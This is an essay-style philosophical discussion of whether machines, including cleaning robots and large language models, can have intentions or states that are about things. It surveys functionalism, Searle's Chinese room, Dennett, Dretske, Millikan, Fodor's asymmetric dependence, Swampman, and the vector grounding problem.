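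Inputs and outputs raise the same problem. The small theory of docking mentions wheels and a battery, so a ship's captain could never satisfy it. A theory that mentions arms and legs excludes creatures without limbs, and one that mentions nerve impulses excludes every machine. A theory that identifies inputs and outputs only by number excludes almost nothing. If a rich man manipulated Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits followed the same pattern as his mental states, the theory would imply that the economy had a mind.

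Block claims only that functionalists need a description of inputs and outputs that fits all creatures with minds and nothing else, not that this refutes functionalism. Without such a description, an engineer does not know what to build. But the lack of a good theory doesn't show that intention is something more than organisation. When we feel sure that the Martians have intentions and Bolivia's economy does not, we may be relying on differences in organisation that nobody has yet described.

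### How far down a functional description can go

The complaint that functionalists describe only what a state does makes functional description sound superficial. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels of it, and only one concerns outward behaviour. Their subject is consciousness, but the scheme can also be used to describe the cleaning robot:

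1. **Behaviour:** the robot goes to its dock when the battery is low.
2. **Computation:** it consults a map and works out a route, while the cheaper model turns at random.
3. **Physical causal structure:** an ordinary chip passes data between memory and processor on a fixed schedule, while the neurons in a brain constantly act on one another.
4. **Organism:** an animal works to keep itself alive. The robot recharges itself but leaves all other upkeep to its owner.
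5. **Organism and environment:** the robot's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves.

Chandaria and colleagues treat behaviourism as a "shallow" functionalism, which stops at the first level. They borrow David Chalmers's term *quasi-belief* for what we can establish at that level. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it really has the belief. They also urge caution about language models because developers train them to reproduce patterns in human conversation, which makes imitation a rival explanation for what they produce. Block makes a similar point about his hollow-headed body, which winces because someone designed it to wince as we do.

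Describing function at a deeper level can distinguish systems that match at a shallower one. Block's look-up table can match his aunt's behaviour but not her computation. The crowd in China can follow a brain's table of states without copying how neurons act on one another. So someone who says functionalism leaves out the intention may only be asking for a description of function at a deeper level.

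The choice of level also determines whether a simulated intention is a real one. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a simulated calculator really adds, although a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. If intending depends only on computation, a program that carries out the right computation really intends, but if it depends on physical causal structure or on staying alive, the same program may only simulate intending. Block's dilemma applies here too, because a deeper level leaves fewer things that can intend.

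### Anderson's mining robot

We have to decide where a system ends before we can describe its organisation. Block leaves that decision to whoever is describing the system. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, argues that we therefore cannot determine what a robot wants from a functional account. He is criticising "functional intentionality", roughly the view that a system believes something if one of its states represents that thing and functions as a belief.

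In his story, a man named John spends his family's fortune on a robot, Robby, which mines a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. After some years the market for C1 collapses. John discovers that Robby's C1 detector responds to a valuable solvent, C2, on another planet, where conditions distort the robot's sensors in a different way. Robby mines the solvent successfully but keeps announcing that it has found C1.

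John solves this with two cheap translation modules. One, between Robby's language centre and its voice, changes "C1" to "C2". The other, behind the microphones, changes "C2" back to "C1". Robby's central system still produces "I want to extract C1", and its language centre still receives "C1", but other people hear "I want to extract C2".

If the modules are parts of Robby, its speech and work both suggest that it wants C2. If they are devices that John has attached to Robby, it may still want C1. Anderson thinks that a functional account doesn't settle whether the modules are parts or attachments, and he calls this the composition problem.

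Anderson compares Robby with Sally, who is kidnapped and taken to an alien planet. Her senses malfunction there, so she believes she is at home growing flowers when she is actually mining C2. Implanting translation modules in her brain would not give her a desire to mine. If she learned the truth after fifty years, she could rightly protest that she had thought she was growing plants. Anderson concludes that what Sally wants depends on the conscious states that make it possible to wrong her. On his view, a machine can have beliefs and desires of its own only if it is also an object of moral concern.

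A functionalist might reply that words come to refer to whatever regularly causes us to use them, so after long enough on the new planet, Robby's "C1" would mean C2. Anderson answers that we could decide how long is long enough only by consulting our own interests.

Anderson assumes that Robby is not conscious, and accepts that his argument will not persuade anyone who thinks such a capable robot would have to be conscious. The argument also works best against shallow functionalism. He quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim saying that we cannot deny intentional states to creatures that behave exactly as we do. Someone who looks inside Robby can point out that its central system works with sentences about C1, while the modules only swap words and numbers on the way in and out. That is a functional reason to treat the modules as attachments, but it does not settle whether the inner "C1" still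 refers to the medicine after years of responding only to the solvent.

### Physics also describes things by what they do

Functionalists can make a more general reply to the symptom objection. Physicists describe mass by how strongly an object resists a push and attracts other objects, and charge by which things an object attracts and repels. We don't usually object that they have described only the symptoms of mass and charge. Critics have to explain why intentions are different, and what is left over once we have described everything an intention does. If the leftover part affects what the agent thinks or does, functionalists can add it to T. If it affects nothing, it is hard to see how anyone could know that they had it, or why they should care.

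Block challenges the comparison with physics. Suppose we define being a proton by Lewis's method, replacing the word "proton" with a variable. According to Block, current physics treats protons and antiprotons as mirror images, so the same definition fits both. Yet they differ, because a proton and an antiproton annihilate each other and two protons do not. Block does not think this refutes functionalism about the mind. A psychological theory has inputs and outputs to anchor it, and functionalists may hold that mental states, unlike protons, consist in their causal relations. But they would then need a reason for treating mental states differently, and could no longer say they were only doing what physicists do.

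Critics can easily say what functionalism leaves out of pain and why it matters. If the crowd in China did everything that pain makes us do but nothing hurt, the feeling would be missing, and everyone cares about that. Anderson similarly argues that even if Robby has real wants, John, who has 25 relatives to support, has little reason to worry about frustrating a robot that feels nothing. But that shows only that unconscious wants may matter less, not that Robby has none.

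It is harder to say what a functional definition of intention would leave out. Suppose a woman has decided to visit her brother. She has bought a ticket, turned down other invitations and would go by bus if the trains stopped, and her inner states are organised as ours are. She hardly seems to need anything more to intend to visit him, except that those states must be about her brother. Early in *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block sets aside the way some mental states depend on more than inner organisation. He notes that a newly created duplicate of you would be organised exactly as you are but would not remember your childhood, because it never had one. Similarly, a duplicate of the woman made this morning would set off for the same house without ever having had contact with her brother. The definition of intending to dock has a similar gap. F3 replaced the belief that the dock is in the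 hall, but the definition only requires F3 to help cause F1 and to help send the wheels to the hall, not to be about the dock.

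## Can a program mean anything by itself, or only what people lend it?

The philosopher John Searle argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program can by itself make a machine's states be about anything. On his view, the symbols in a computer mean something only to the people who program and use it.

Searle argues against a view he calls strong AI, on which a computer with the right program literally understands things, and the program explains how people understand them too. He doesn't object to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example is a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program contained general information about restaurants, so it could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger,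 even though that wasn't stated in the story.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He is given a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with rules for which symbols to hand back. All the rules identify symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch background information, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he returns answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and people outside find both sets of answers equally good, although he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

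Searle restated the argument in a 1990 article, which MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015) excerpts:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic: they consist of rules for handling symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

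The third premise is the disputed one. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. Later research proved that light is electromagnetic, and they argued that research might likewise prove that meaning is a matter of syntax. In MIT's excerpts, Searle replies that electromagnetism has physical effects for scientists to investigate, whereas zeros and ones as such do nothing except lead to the next step of the program. He adds that if he got bored in the Chinese room, he could treat the symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window read them as predictions about the stock market. He sees no limit to the meanings people could assign to the symbols.

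That reply may exaggerate how easy it is to reinterpret symbols. A chess interpretation of them would have to fit every exchange in a long conversation, and few interpretations would. But even if only one interpretation fitted, Searle could still ask why the symbols should mean that to the computer.

Better performance doesn't answer Searle's Chinese room argument. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models fatally undermine it, but Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so a critic has to point to something in how the models work. Searle also considers neural networks, in which many simple units operate at once. He imagines a gym full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit, and none of whom knows Chinese. Since one person working step by step could carry out the same computation, he thinks the network doesn't understand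 Chinese any more than the room does.

### Looking for understanding outside the man

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that understands Chinese as a whole. The system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

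This inference is weak, because a part of a person can do things that the person does not. For example, a woman has not swallowed a bacterium just because one of her white blood cells has. Block defends the systems reply along these lines. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, he thinks that Searle in the room understands English and, without being aware of it, implements a second system that understands Chinese. If the second system's answers in Chinese expressed a hatred of hamburgers, the man might not share it.

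Searle replies that the English and Chinese systems have nothing in common. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things, since we can describe digestion as information processing. A defender can point out that stomachs don't answer questions about restaurants, but that reply appeals to behaviour, and Searle designed the room to show that behaviour is not enough. He has not proved that the system lacks understanding, but his opponents have offered little reason, beyond its program and its good answers, to think it has any.

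The same stalemate arises for intention. Suppose the man hands out a written promise in Chinese to water a neighbour's plants. He doesn't intend to water them, because he doesn't know what he has promised. If the system intends to water them, it has no way to reach them.

### Adding a body or copying a brain

The robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that the program controls real movements. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough, because the reply adds causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what the camera sees, and he doesn't intend to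 move the robot's arm. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states at all.

Searle is right about the concession. *Artefacts*, a textbook discussion of the dispute, makes the similar point that sensors and motors deepen a machine's intentionality but make it less purely a computing system. Searle's own case of the man inside the robot proves less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the robot reply with causal theories of reference, which explain what a word refers to by its causal links with things. If a certain symbol arrives whenever the camera faces a charging dock, that link exists whether or not the man knows about it, so his ignorance shows only that he doesn't mean "dock" by the symbol.

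In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies the sequence of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answers by imagining a man who operates water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after the right "firings", Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the program copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce intentional states.

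But as with Block's crowd in China, the fact that no part understands does little to show that the whole doesn't. The pipes are also harder to dismiss than Block's look-up table, because they reproduce the whole pattern of activity in a brain that does understand. Searle therefore needs to say what nerve cells contribute besides the pattern.

Searle also considers a robot with a simulated brain that behaves just like a person. He admits that we could not resist crediting it with intentionality, but says we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He thinks we credit dogs and apes with intentionality partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us.

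### Which causal powers?

Searle says that we are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. He allows that Martians might think with brains made of something else. But he claims that brain processes cause intentionality, so anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

Searle compares intentionality to photosynthesis and milk production. Nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar, or a simulation of milk production to make milk. In theory, people can build a computer from small stones and a roll of toilet paper, and he thinks these are plainly the wrong kind of stuff to understand a story.

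But the claim that a machine needs the brain's causal powers tells an engineer very little, because it doesn't say which ones. A brain has many, including the power to produce heat, and a machine needs only those that produce intentionality. Searle himself calls the requirement a trivial consequence of his view that brains cause intentionality. The comparison with photosynthesis also fails here, because a chemist can test an artificial leaf for sugar, but we have no similar test for intentionality. We can observe a machine's behavior, but Searle does not accept this as proof once we know that a program is responsible.

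Dennett suggests that people may accept Searle's claim because they confuse it with a more defensible one, that no digital computer could do the brain's job of controlling swift behaviour. Engineers could test the second claim by building machines and timing them. Searle's claim would still stand if a computer passed every such test, so he needs some other way to tell which of the brain's powers matter, and part of his answer involves consciousness.

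### Does a machine compute anything by itself?

Searle's Chinese room argument was meant to show that symbols don't have meanings by their nature. In making it, he assumed that computers really do handle symbols. In a later lecture, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990), he withdrew that assumption and argued that physical things are not symbols by their nature either.

Mathematicians define computation as manipulating symbols such as 0 and 1. But no physical property makes something a 0. Engineers may let four volts stand for one digit and seven for the other, and in theory they could use water pipes or trained pigeons instead. We define a carburettor by its physical effects, though, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. Searle concludes that a physical state is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one.

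John Searle argues that, under the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. He concedes that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the program's states to cause one another in the right way. But he thinks the deeper problem would remain. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would not function as chairs until someone used them that way, and he thinks the same is true of computers.

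One common reply is that a task requiring intelligence can be broken down into steps so simple that none requires an intelligent agent inside the machine. For example, a machine can multiply six by eight by repeatedly adding six, and it can add by following simple rules for printing and erasing zeros and ones. Searle answers that someone must still treat something in the machine as zeros and ones. In The New York Review of Books, he allowed that people might yet give a clear sense to the question of whether brains are computers by nature, but said that nobody had done so.

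This argument is more damaging to the idea that the mind is a program than to functionalism in general. In Lewis's method, the states have to cause one another and the behaviour, but they don't have to be symbols. When the cleaning robot's battery runs low, a drop in voltage sends the robot to the hall whether or not anyone reads the voltage as "20 per cent". Searle can still say that the voltage is not about the battery, but he needs the Chinese room or some other argument about meaning to support that.

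Searle also says that hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks about them. Dennett agrees that hearts are for pumping, but argues that claims about what an organ is for always involve interpretation, as do claims about what a thought means.

### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett starts from an American drinks machine moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin just as it accepted US quarters. Physics determines which objects the machine accepts, but not which of them it accepts by mistake.

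Suppose the machine has a counter that reads 1,435,792 when it leaves the United States. Dennett says that neither the counter nor anything else inside the machine settles whether accepting its first Panamanian coin is a mistake or a correct detection. If the local drinks company chose the machine because it could detect that coin, the first detection is correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its accepting state means nothing there until someone puts it to use.

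Searle can accept all this, because a vending machine has only derived intentionality. He and Dennett disagree about people. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones, who has seen many horses, finds himself on a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species, and he sees one through a window. Believers in original intentionality say there must be a fact about whether he mistakenly thinks it is a horse or correctly thinks it is one of the other animals. Dennett says there need not be. He would settle what Jones thinks, as far as anyone can, the same way he settles what the vending machine detects.

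### The robot that guards its maker

Suppose you want to live in the 25th century. You can sleep in a capsule until 2401, but the capsule needs power and protection, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. A building couldn't move if someone decided to put a road through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger.

You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, your robot will have to compete with their robots for fuel or form alliances with them. It will also need to monitor its own states, and could probably tell you what it takes them to mean. It will set itself smaller goals in order to protect you, and some of these may turn out badly. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you and serve a different cause.

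Dennett uses the story to argue as follows:

1. The robot is an artefact, which someone built to serve a purpose.
2. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's states have only derived intentionality, however independently it acts.
3. We are in the same position as the robot, because natural selection built our bodies as machines for preserving genes, as the biologist Richard Dawkins describes.
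4. Therefore, if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours.

Dennett thinks our thoughts are real and meaningful, but that they are about things in the same derived way as the robot's states. He says that if anything deserves to be called the original source of aboutness, it is natural selection.

The robot's change of cause makes the second step harder to believe. You can hardly have lent it the purpose of abandoning you, since the purpose you lent it was to protect you. A defender of the step might reply that shuffling the words of a letter can produce a sentence its writer would hate, and that the new sentence still gets its meaning from people who know the language. But unlike a shuffled letter, the robot plans and acts for its new cause over many years.

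### Does natural selection lend meaning?

The third step compares natural selection to an engineer. The engineer who designs a coin detector has thoughts about coins, and these give the detector's states their meaning. Natural selection, as Dennett himself stresses, has no foresight and represents nothing, so it has no aboutness of its own to lend. He replies that selection still favours features for reasons, since hearts survived because they pump blood and not because they make a rhythmic sound. But such a reason isn't a thought about hearts in the way that the engineer has thoughts about coins.

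Natural selection may explain why we have thoughts without being the source of what they mean, just as lightning can start a fire that gives off its own heat. If derived intentionality is aboutness that comes from someone's interpretation or purposes, then having evolved does not make our intentionality derived. Searle already believes that physical processes in the brain cause our intentionality, and he can add that evolution produced the brain.

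Dennett's comparison is still a problem for anyone who says that design rules out original intentionality. *Artefacts* describes people made by scientists through biochemical synthesis, with the same kind of cells as ours. It would be strange to say that their thoughts were only about what the scientists had in mind. Two robots could also be identical even though an engineer designed one and millions of years of blind trial and error produced the other. Anyone who says that only the second has original intentionality must explain why its history matters so much. Dretske, whom Dennett also lists as an opponent, did think that history mattered. He said that the survival robot might acquire original intentionality by learning but could not have it when first built.

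Searle allows that an artefact with a suitable nervous system could think, so Dennett isn't quite right to count him among those who deny that artefacts can have original intentionality. Searle would object that the survival robot only runs a program. The story doesn't answer that objection, but it makes it more urgent for Searle to say what causal powers the robot still lacks after centuries of planning, bargaining and changing its mind.

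### Why is one interpretation better than another?

Dennett has his own difficulty, which he illustrates with a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. The signal from the frog's eye is wrong if it means "fly" but right if it means "small dark thing moving". If we widened the meaning to include whatever sets the signal off, we would never find an error.

Dennett prefers the interpretation of a signal that explains why the mechanism producing it is useful. Many animals have nerve cells that respond to vertically symmetrical patterns. In a world without buildings, almost the only such patterns are other animals facing the viewer, so he interprets the signal as meaning roughly "someone is looking at you". This explains why a fish gets ready to flee when it receives the signal. But the signal might also mean "predator", or "predator, rival or mate". Where several interpretations work equally well,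 Dennett says none is uniquely correct.

Dennett accepts the same result for human thoughts. Many people find this hard to believe because, as the philosopher Saul Kripke puts it, surely I know directly that I mean addition by "plus". Dennett answers that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean.

An interpretation is a thought about something, so it is a poor starting point for explaining how anything comes to be about something else. Dretske, quoted by Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, compares this to a recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient. Dennett can reply that the signal from a frog's eye helped frogs catch flies long before anyone interpreted it. But then facts about frogs and flies are at least part of what makes "fly" a better reading of the signal than "small dark thing moving". He has to explain how far such facts determine what a signal means,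 and why they don't determine it completely.

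## Can aboutness be built from parts that have none?

Dretske accepted Searle's point that handling symbols is not enough for meaning, and asked what an engineer would have to add to build a mind. Dretske (1994), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, compares the theory he wants to a recipe. His son once assembled a television from a kit and learned almost nothing about how televisions work, so building a thing doesn't guarantee understanding it. But Dretske thinks nobody understands a thing without knowing how to make it out of parts they already understand. His rule that a recipe for candy can't include candy as an ingredient, which counted against Dennett's interpreter, also excludes the engineer's purposes from a recipe for a mind.

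Dretske finds his first ingredient in instruments such as compasses. A needle indicates north whether or not anyone reads it, and he is willing to count this as a very simple kind of original intentionality. It falls well short of thought because an indication, as Dretske defines it, cannot be false the way a belief can.

### The sunlit window

Suppose the cleaning robot also has a dock detector. The dock gives off a pattern of infrared light. When a sensor picks up the pattern, an internal state, D, comes on, and the wheels turn towards the source. On bright afternoons, sunlight through a blind produces a similar pattern, and the robot drives to the window and bumps into the wall below it.

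Windows cause D just as docks do. If D is about whatever causes it, then it is about docks-or-windows, and the robot at the window is right. But we want to say that D is about docks and that the robot has made a mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this Fodor's disjunction problem, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A theory of aboutness has to explain how a state can be about one thing when other things sometimes trigger it by mistake.

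The problem is easy to see in Dretske's definition of information, which Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, sets out. A state v carries the information that i when

*P(i | v) = 1,*

where i is the smallest set of conditions for which this holds. Imagine that D comes on a hundred times, 95 times at the dock and five times at the window. Dretske means what the laws of nature guarantee and not a tally, but a tally gives the idea. The probability of a dock, given D, is 0.95. The probability of a dock or a window is 1, so that is the information D carries. If a bicycle reflector could also set it off, we would have to add reflectors to the list. However long the list grows, D never carries false information, and so it does not yet represent anything.

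### Learning to use an indicator

Dretske's second ingredient is learning. Suppose D at first has no effect on a robot's wheels, and the robot rolls about at random. Sometimes, while D is on, the robot happens to roll towards the source of the light and its battery starts to charge. A learning rule then strengthens the link between D and that movement. Rolling towards a window doesn't charge the battery, so it doesn't strengthen the link. After enough trials, D steers the robot.

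D still comes on at windows, but it gained control of the wheels because of the times when a dock was there. Dretske concludes that D has therefore acquired the function of indicating docks. When D comes on at a window, it fails to perform that function, which is the mistake we were looking for. In Rupert's example, both cows and horses set off the same state in a creature. If acting on that state was useful with cows and never with horses, the state is about cows.

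Dretske also wanted the meaning of a state to help explain what the creature does. When an opera singer's high note breaks a glass, the sound alone breaks it, whatever the words mean. Similarly, a voltage turns the robot's wheels regardless of what the voltage is about. Dretske calls the voltage the triggering cause. He adds a structuring cause, which explains why this voltage turns the wheels towards the light rather than, say, starting the brushes. In the robot that learned, the structuring cause is the fact that D went with docks.

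This gives him a reason to deny that an engineer can simply assign the function. Suppose an engineer solders D to the wheels. D then steers the robot because the engineer believed D went with docks and wanted the robot to charge. The engineer would have soldered the same wire even if that belief had been false and D had responded only to windows. In the other robot, a D that responded only to windows would never have gained control. The soldered robot's behaviour therefore depends on the engineer's thought about docks, which already has the aboutness that was supposed to be built from parts without it. Like Dennett's survival robot, the soldered robot could still acquire aboutness of its own by learning.

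An engineer wrote the learning rule too, and decided that charging should count as success. But the rule strengthens whatever inner state accompanies charging, so the engineer need not know that D exists. A more serious difficulty is that every successful trip ended at something that was both a dock and a source of electricity. The learning therefore rules out that D is about windows, but leaves open whether it is about docks or about anything that charges a battery.

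### What the users of a state need

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan starts with the part of the system that uses the state. In the robot this is the steering routine, whose job is to get the battery charged. Heading for the light gets the battery charged only if the light comes from a dock, so D means that a dock is there. How often D comes on at docks doesn't matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that prey animals may often represent a predator where there is none, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. A rabbit's alarm state could be wrong nine times in ten and still be about predators, if the times it is right explain why rabbits have it.

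A function in this sense is what a thing is supposed to do, whether or not it does it. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan gives the example of the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer. The diagram shows how the dryer ought to work, and the owner needs it in case the dryer stops working that way. Natural selection and learning set a similar standard for eyes and brains without anyone drawing a diagram.

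Unlike Dennett, Millikan treats the history of selection as prior to any interpretation of it. What selection favoured can be vague in places, and there may be no fact about whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "food". But she denies that this vagueness spreads to everything else the frog represents. She also warns against treating a lack of evidence about the past as a lack of facts about it. On her view, some uncertainty between "dock" and "charger" is tolerable, since neither reading includes windows.

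Millikan attributes functions to designed machines more readily than Dretske does. She counts as design both what natural selection produces and what its products, such as engineers, produce. The soldered robot's D therefore has a real function and can really be wrong. But the robot has that standard of correctness through an engineer's purposes, so its aboutness is derived on the definition used here. It is less clear whether the aboutness would be derived if a company tried thousands of random circuits and kept the ones that brought most robots home, without knowing what any part of them responded to. Millikan and Dretske agree that a machine's learning can supply the function.

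*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) questions the whole approach, because selection can favour D for indicating docks only if something in the robot already uses D to steer. The theory explains what states mean once that arrangement exists, but not how it began. This gap looks manageable for a robot, because random wiring could connect a sensor to the wheels and learning could then adjust the connection. Nobody has explained as clearly when a state in an animal or a large network goes from merely causing movement to being used by the system as a guide.

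### Fodor's answer without history

Fodor tried to tell errors from correct uses by how a state's causes depend on one another now. Roughly, windows set off D only because docks do, while docks would set it off even if windows didn't. He called this asymmetric dependence. *Covariance II* explains it with a creature whose symbol for mice also responds to shrews, which look like mice. Two statements matter:

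1. If mice didn't cause the symbol, shrews wouldn't.
2. If shrews didn't cause the symbol, mice wouldn't.

On Fodor's theory, a symbol that both mice and shrews set off is about mice if shrews set it off only because mice do, while mice would set it off even if shrews didn't. A shrew that sets it off then causes an error.

*Covariance II* objects that shrews might stop causing the symbol either because they no longer look like mice or because things that look like mice no longer cause it. In the latter case, mice would also stop causing it, so the second statement would be true after all. A defender can answer that the first change is smaller, and that we should judge such statements by the smallest change that makes the "if" part true.

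This answer creates a new problem in the robot's case. The smallest change that stops the window setting off D is to draw the curtains, and docks still set it off, as Fodor needs. But the smallest change that stops docks setting off D is to switch off their infrared lights, and the window still sets it off, which he can't allow. So neither link depends on the other. A robot that adjusted its sensor whenever it reached a window and got no charge would come closer to what he wants, because it would easily lose its response to windows but not its response to docks.

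If some version of the theory works, a machine's past is irrelevant to whether it has original aboutness. An engineer could give a new robot original aboutness by building in the right dependencies. A learning robot or a trained network would need the same dependencies, and its training would matter only as a way of producing them.

### Swampman

Davidson's 1987 Swampman case tests whether aboutness depends on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules form an exact duplicate of a living man. Swampman talks and acts as the man would. Under Fodor's theory, he can have thoughts about the things around him. Dretske's and Millikan's theories imply that he has none when he first appears, because he has neither evolved nor learned. That conclusion seems absurd to many philosophers.

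Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, gives the historical theorists' best reason for accepting that Swampman's states represent nothing. Suppose a man is having a heart attack when lightning creates Swampman, his exact double, so that both clutch their chests. The man's heart is failing to do what hearts evolved to do. Swampman's organ has no evolutionary history, so it has no function it could fail to perform, however much it looks like a failing heart. If the same is true of Swampman's brain, none of his states can be wrong, and a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything.

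Another reply is that an imaginary creature can't refute a theory about how real minds work. Millikan denies that there are any swampmen, or even apparent ones, and cites Dennett's remark that a physicist who found a magnet with the wrong structure inside would have bigger problems than what to call it. This is a fair reply to a critic who relies only on what seems absurd. But engineers can describe a less fanciful double. A trained network amounts to a long list of numbers, and anyone can copy the list. The copy exists because the original did well, so a historical theory can treat it like offspring. Suppose a random number generator happens to print the same list. The two networks would work alike in every detail, and examining them would not show which one had states about the world.

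Dretske's essay contains a possible defence of the view that aboutness depends on origin. Nobody can make a genuine $100 bill in a basement, however perfect the result, because a genuine bill has to come from an authorised printer. But money depends on what people accept, so a forged note stops working when everyone knows it is forged, whereas Swampman could learn that lightning created him and still find his way home.

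Teleosemanticists also disagree about whether Swampman's states could ever come to be about anything. Lalor reports Karen Neander's view that without an evolutionary past he can only "replica-learn", since learning needs some perceptual states that already have functions. Lalor thinks a moment may be enough. Suppose the man Swampman duplicates was about to wave away a fly. At the first instant, Swampman's hand moves only because he is built like the man. An instant later, he keeps waving only because there is a fly in front of him and his eyes are following it. From then on, Lalor argues, the states that guide his hand are about the fly. His states would be about nothing if he were moved from planet to planet, each with its own fly-like insect, too fast to finish looking at any of them.

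Lalor's proposal keeps the reasonable part of the demand for a history, that the match between a creature and its surroundings must not be a coincidence. It would also let the soldered robot acquire aboutness on its first trip. But a very short history gives little basis for counting a response as a mistake. If the sunlit window were the first thing to set off D, and the robot steered steadily towards it, Lalor would need some reason not to say that D was about windows.

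### From symbols to vectors

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how a machine's symbols can mean something without a person to interpret them. He compared it to learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every unfamiliar character is defined by more unfamiliar characters. Unlike Searle, Harnad expected engineers to solve the problem. He proposed tying a machine's symbols to two kinds of sensory state, one that preserves the shape of the sensory input and one that picks out the features we use to sort things into categories.

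Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that this ties one representation to another. If a robot links the word "dock" to D, the word is about docks only if D is. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including links to the senses, to other words and to stored facts. They argue that only referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents, solves Harnad's problem.

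Coelho Mollo and Millière think the grounding problem returns for large language models, which train on text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. They call the new version the vector grounding problem because these models turn text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the worry with an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. The octopus seems unable to mean coconuts by the signal for "coconut".

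*The Vector Grounding Problem* (published version, 2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. The model's states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. On the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people who live in the world wrote the text a language model is trained on. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard or read about it from others. A language model's states might carry information about the world in a similar way, through what people have written.

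Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, objects that people often mention coconuts when there are none around, so the word is a poor sign of the fruit. Some researchers rely instead on resemblance, because the distances between the vectors for colour words form a pattern somewhat like that of the colours themselves. Williams replies that such resemblances are easy to find and prove little. The vectors might mirror how people use colour words, and match the colours only because that usage does. He thinks a resemblance can ground meaning if the system exploits it and doing so explains the system's success at a task. He considers it an open question whether language models meet that condition.

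### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Engineers train a network by gradient descent. They run it on an example, measure the error, calculate how much each connection contributed, and change every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. This is more like the robot's learning than natural selection, because an internal state is kept if it helps to reduce the error, but nothing reproduces and no population of rivals competes. Rupert includes backpropagation, the usual method of calculating each connection's contribution, among the processes that can turn a mere carrier of information into a mental representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that language models did not evolve, but finds a useful alternative in Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes much of the evolutionary requirement.

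If this kind of learning is enough, the next question is what it selects states for. A model that predicts text succeeds when it gets the next word right, even if the sentence is false, so its states may have functions that concern only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a solution in later training, in which people rank the model's answers by standards that include truthfulness and the model learns to produce answers they would rank highly. States that help it give true answers are then kept because those answers match the world.

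One difficulty with this argument is how little such training may change inside the model. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) claims that it mostly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were. If so, those representations exist because the model was trained to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* suggests an answer, that the representations persist through the later training because the information they carry is useful. Selection can preserve a representation as well as create one, but if the later training hardly affects these representations, it may not be what preserves them.

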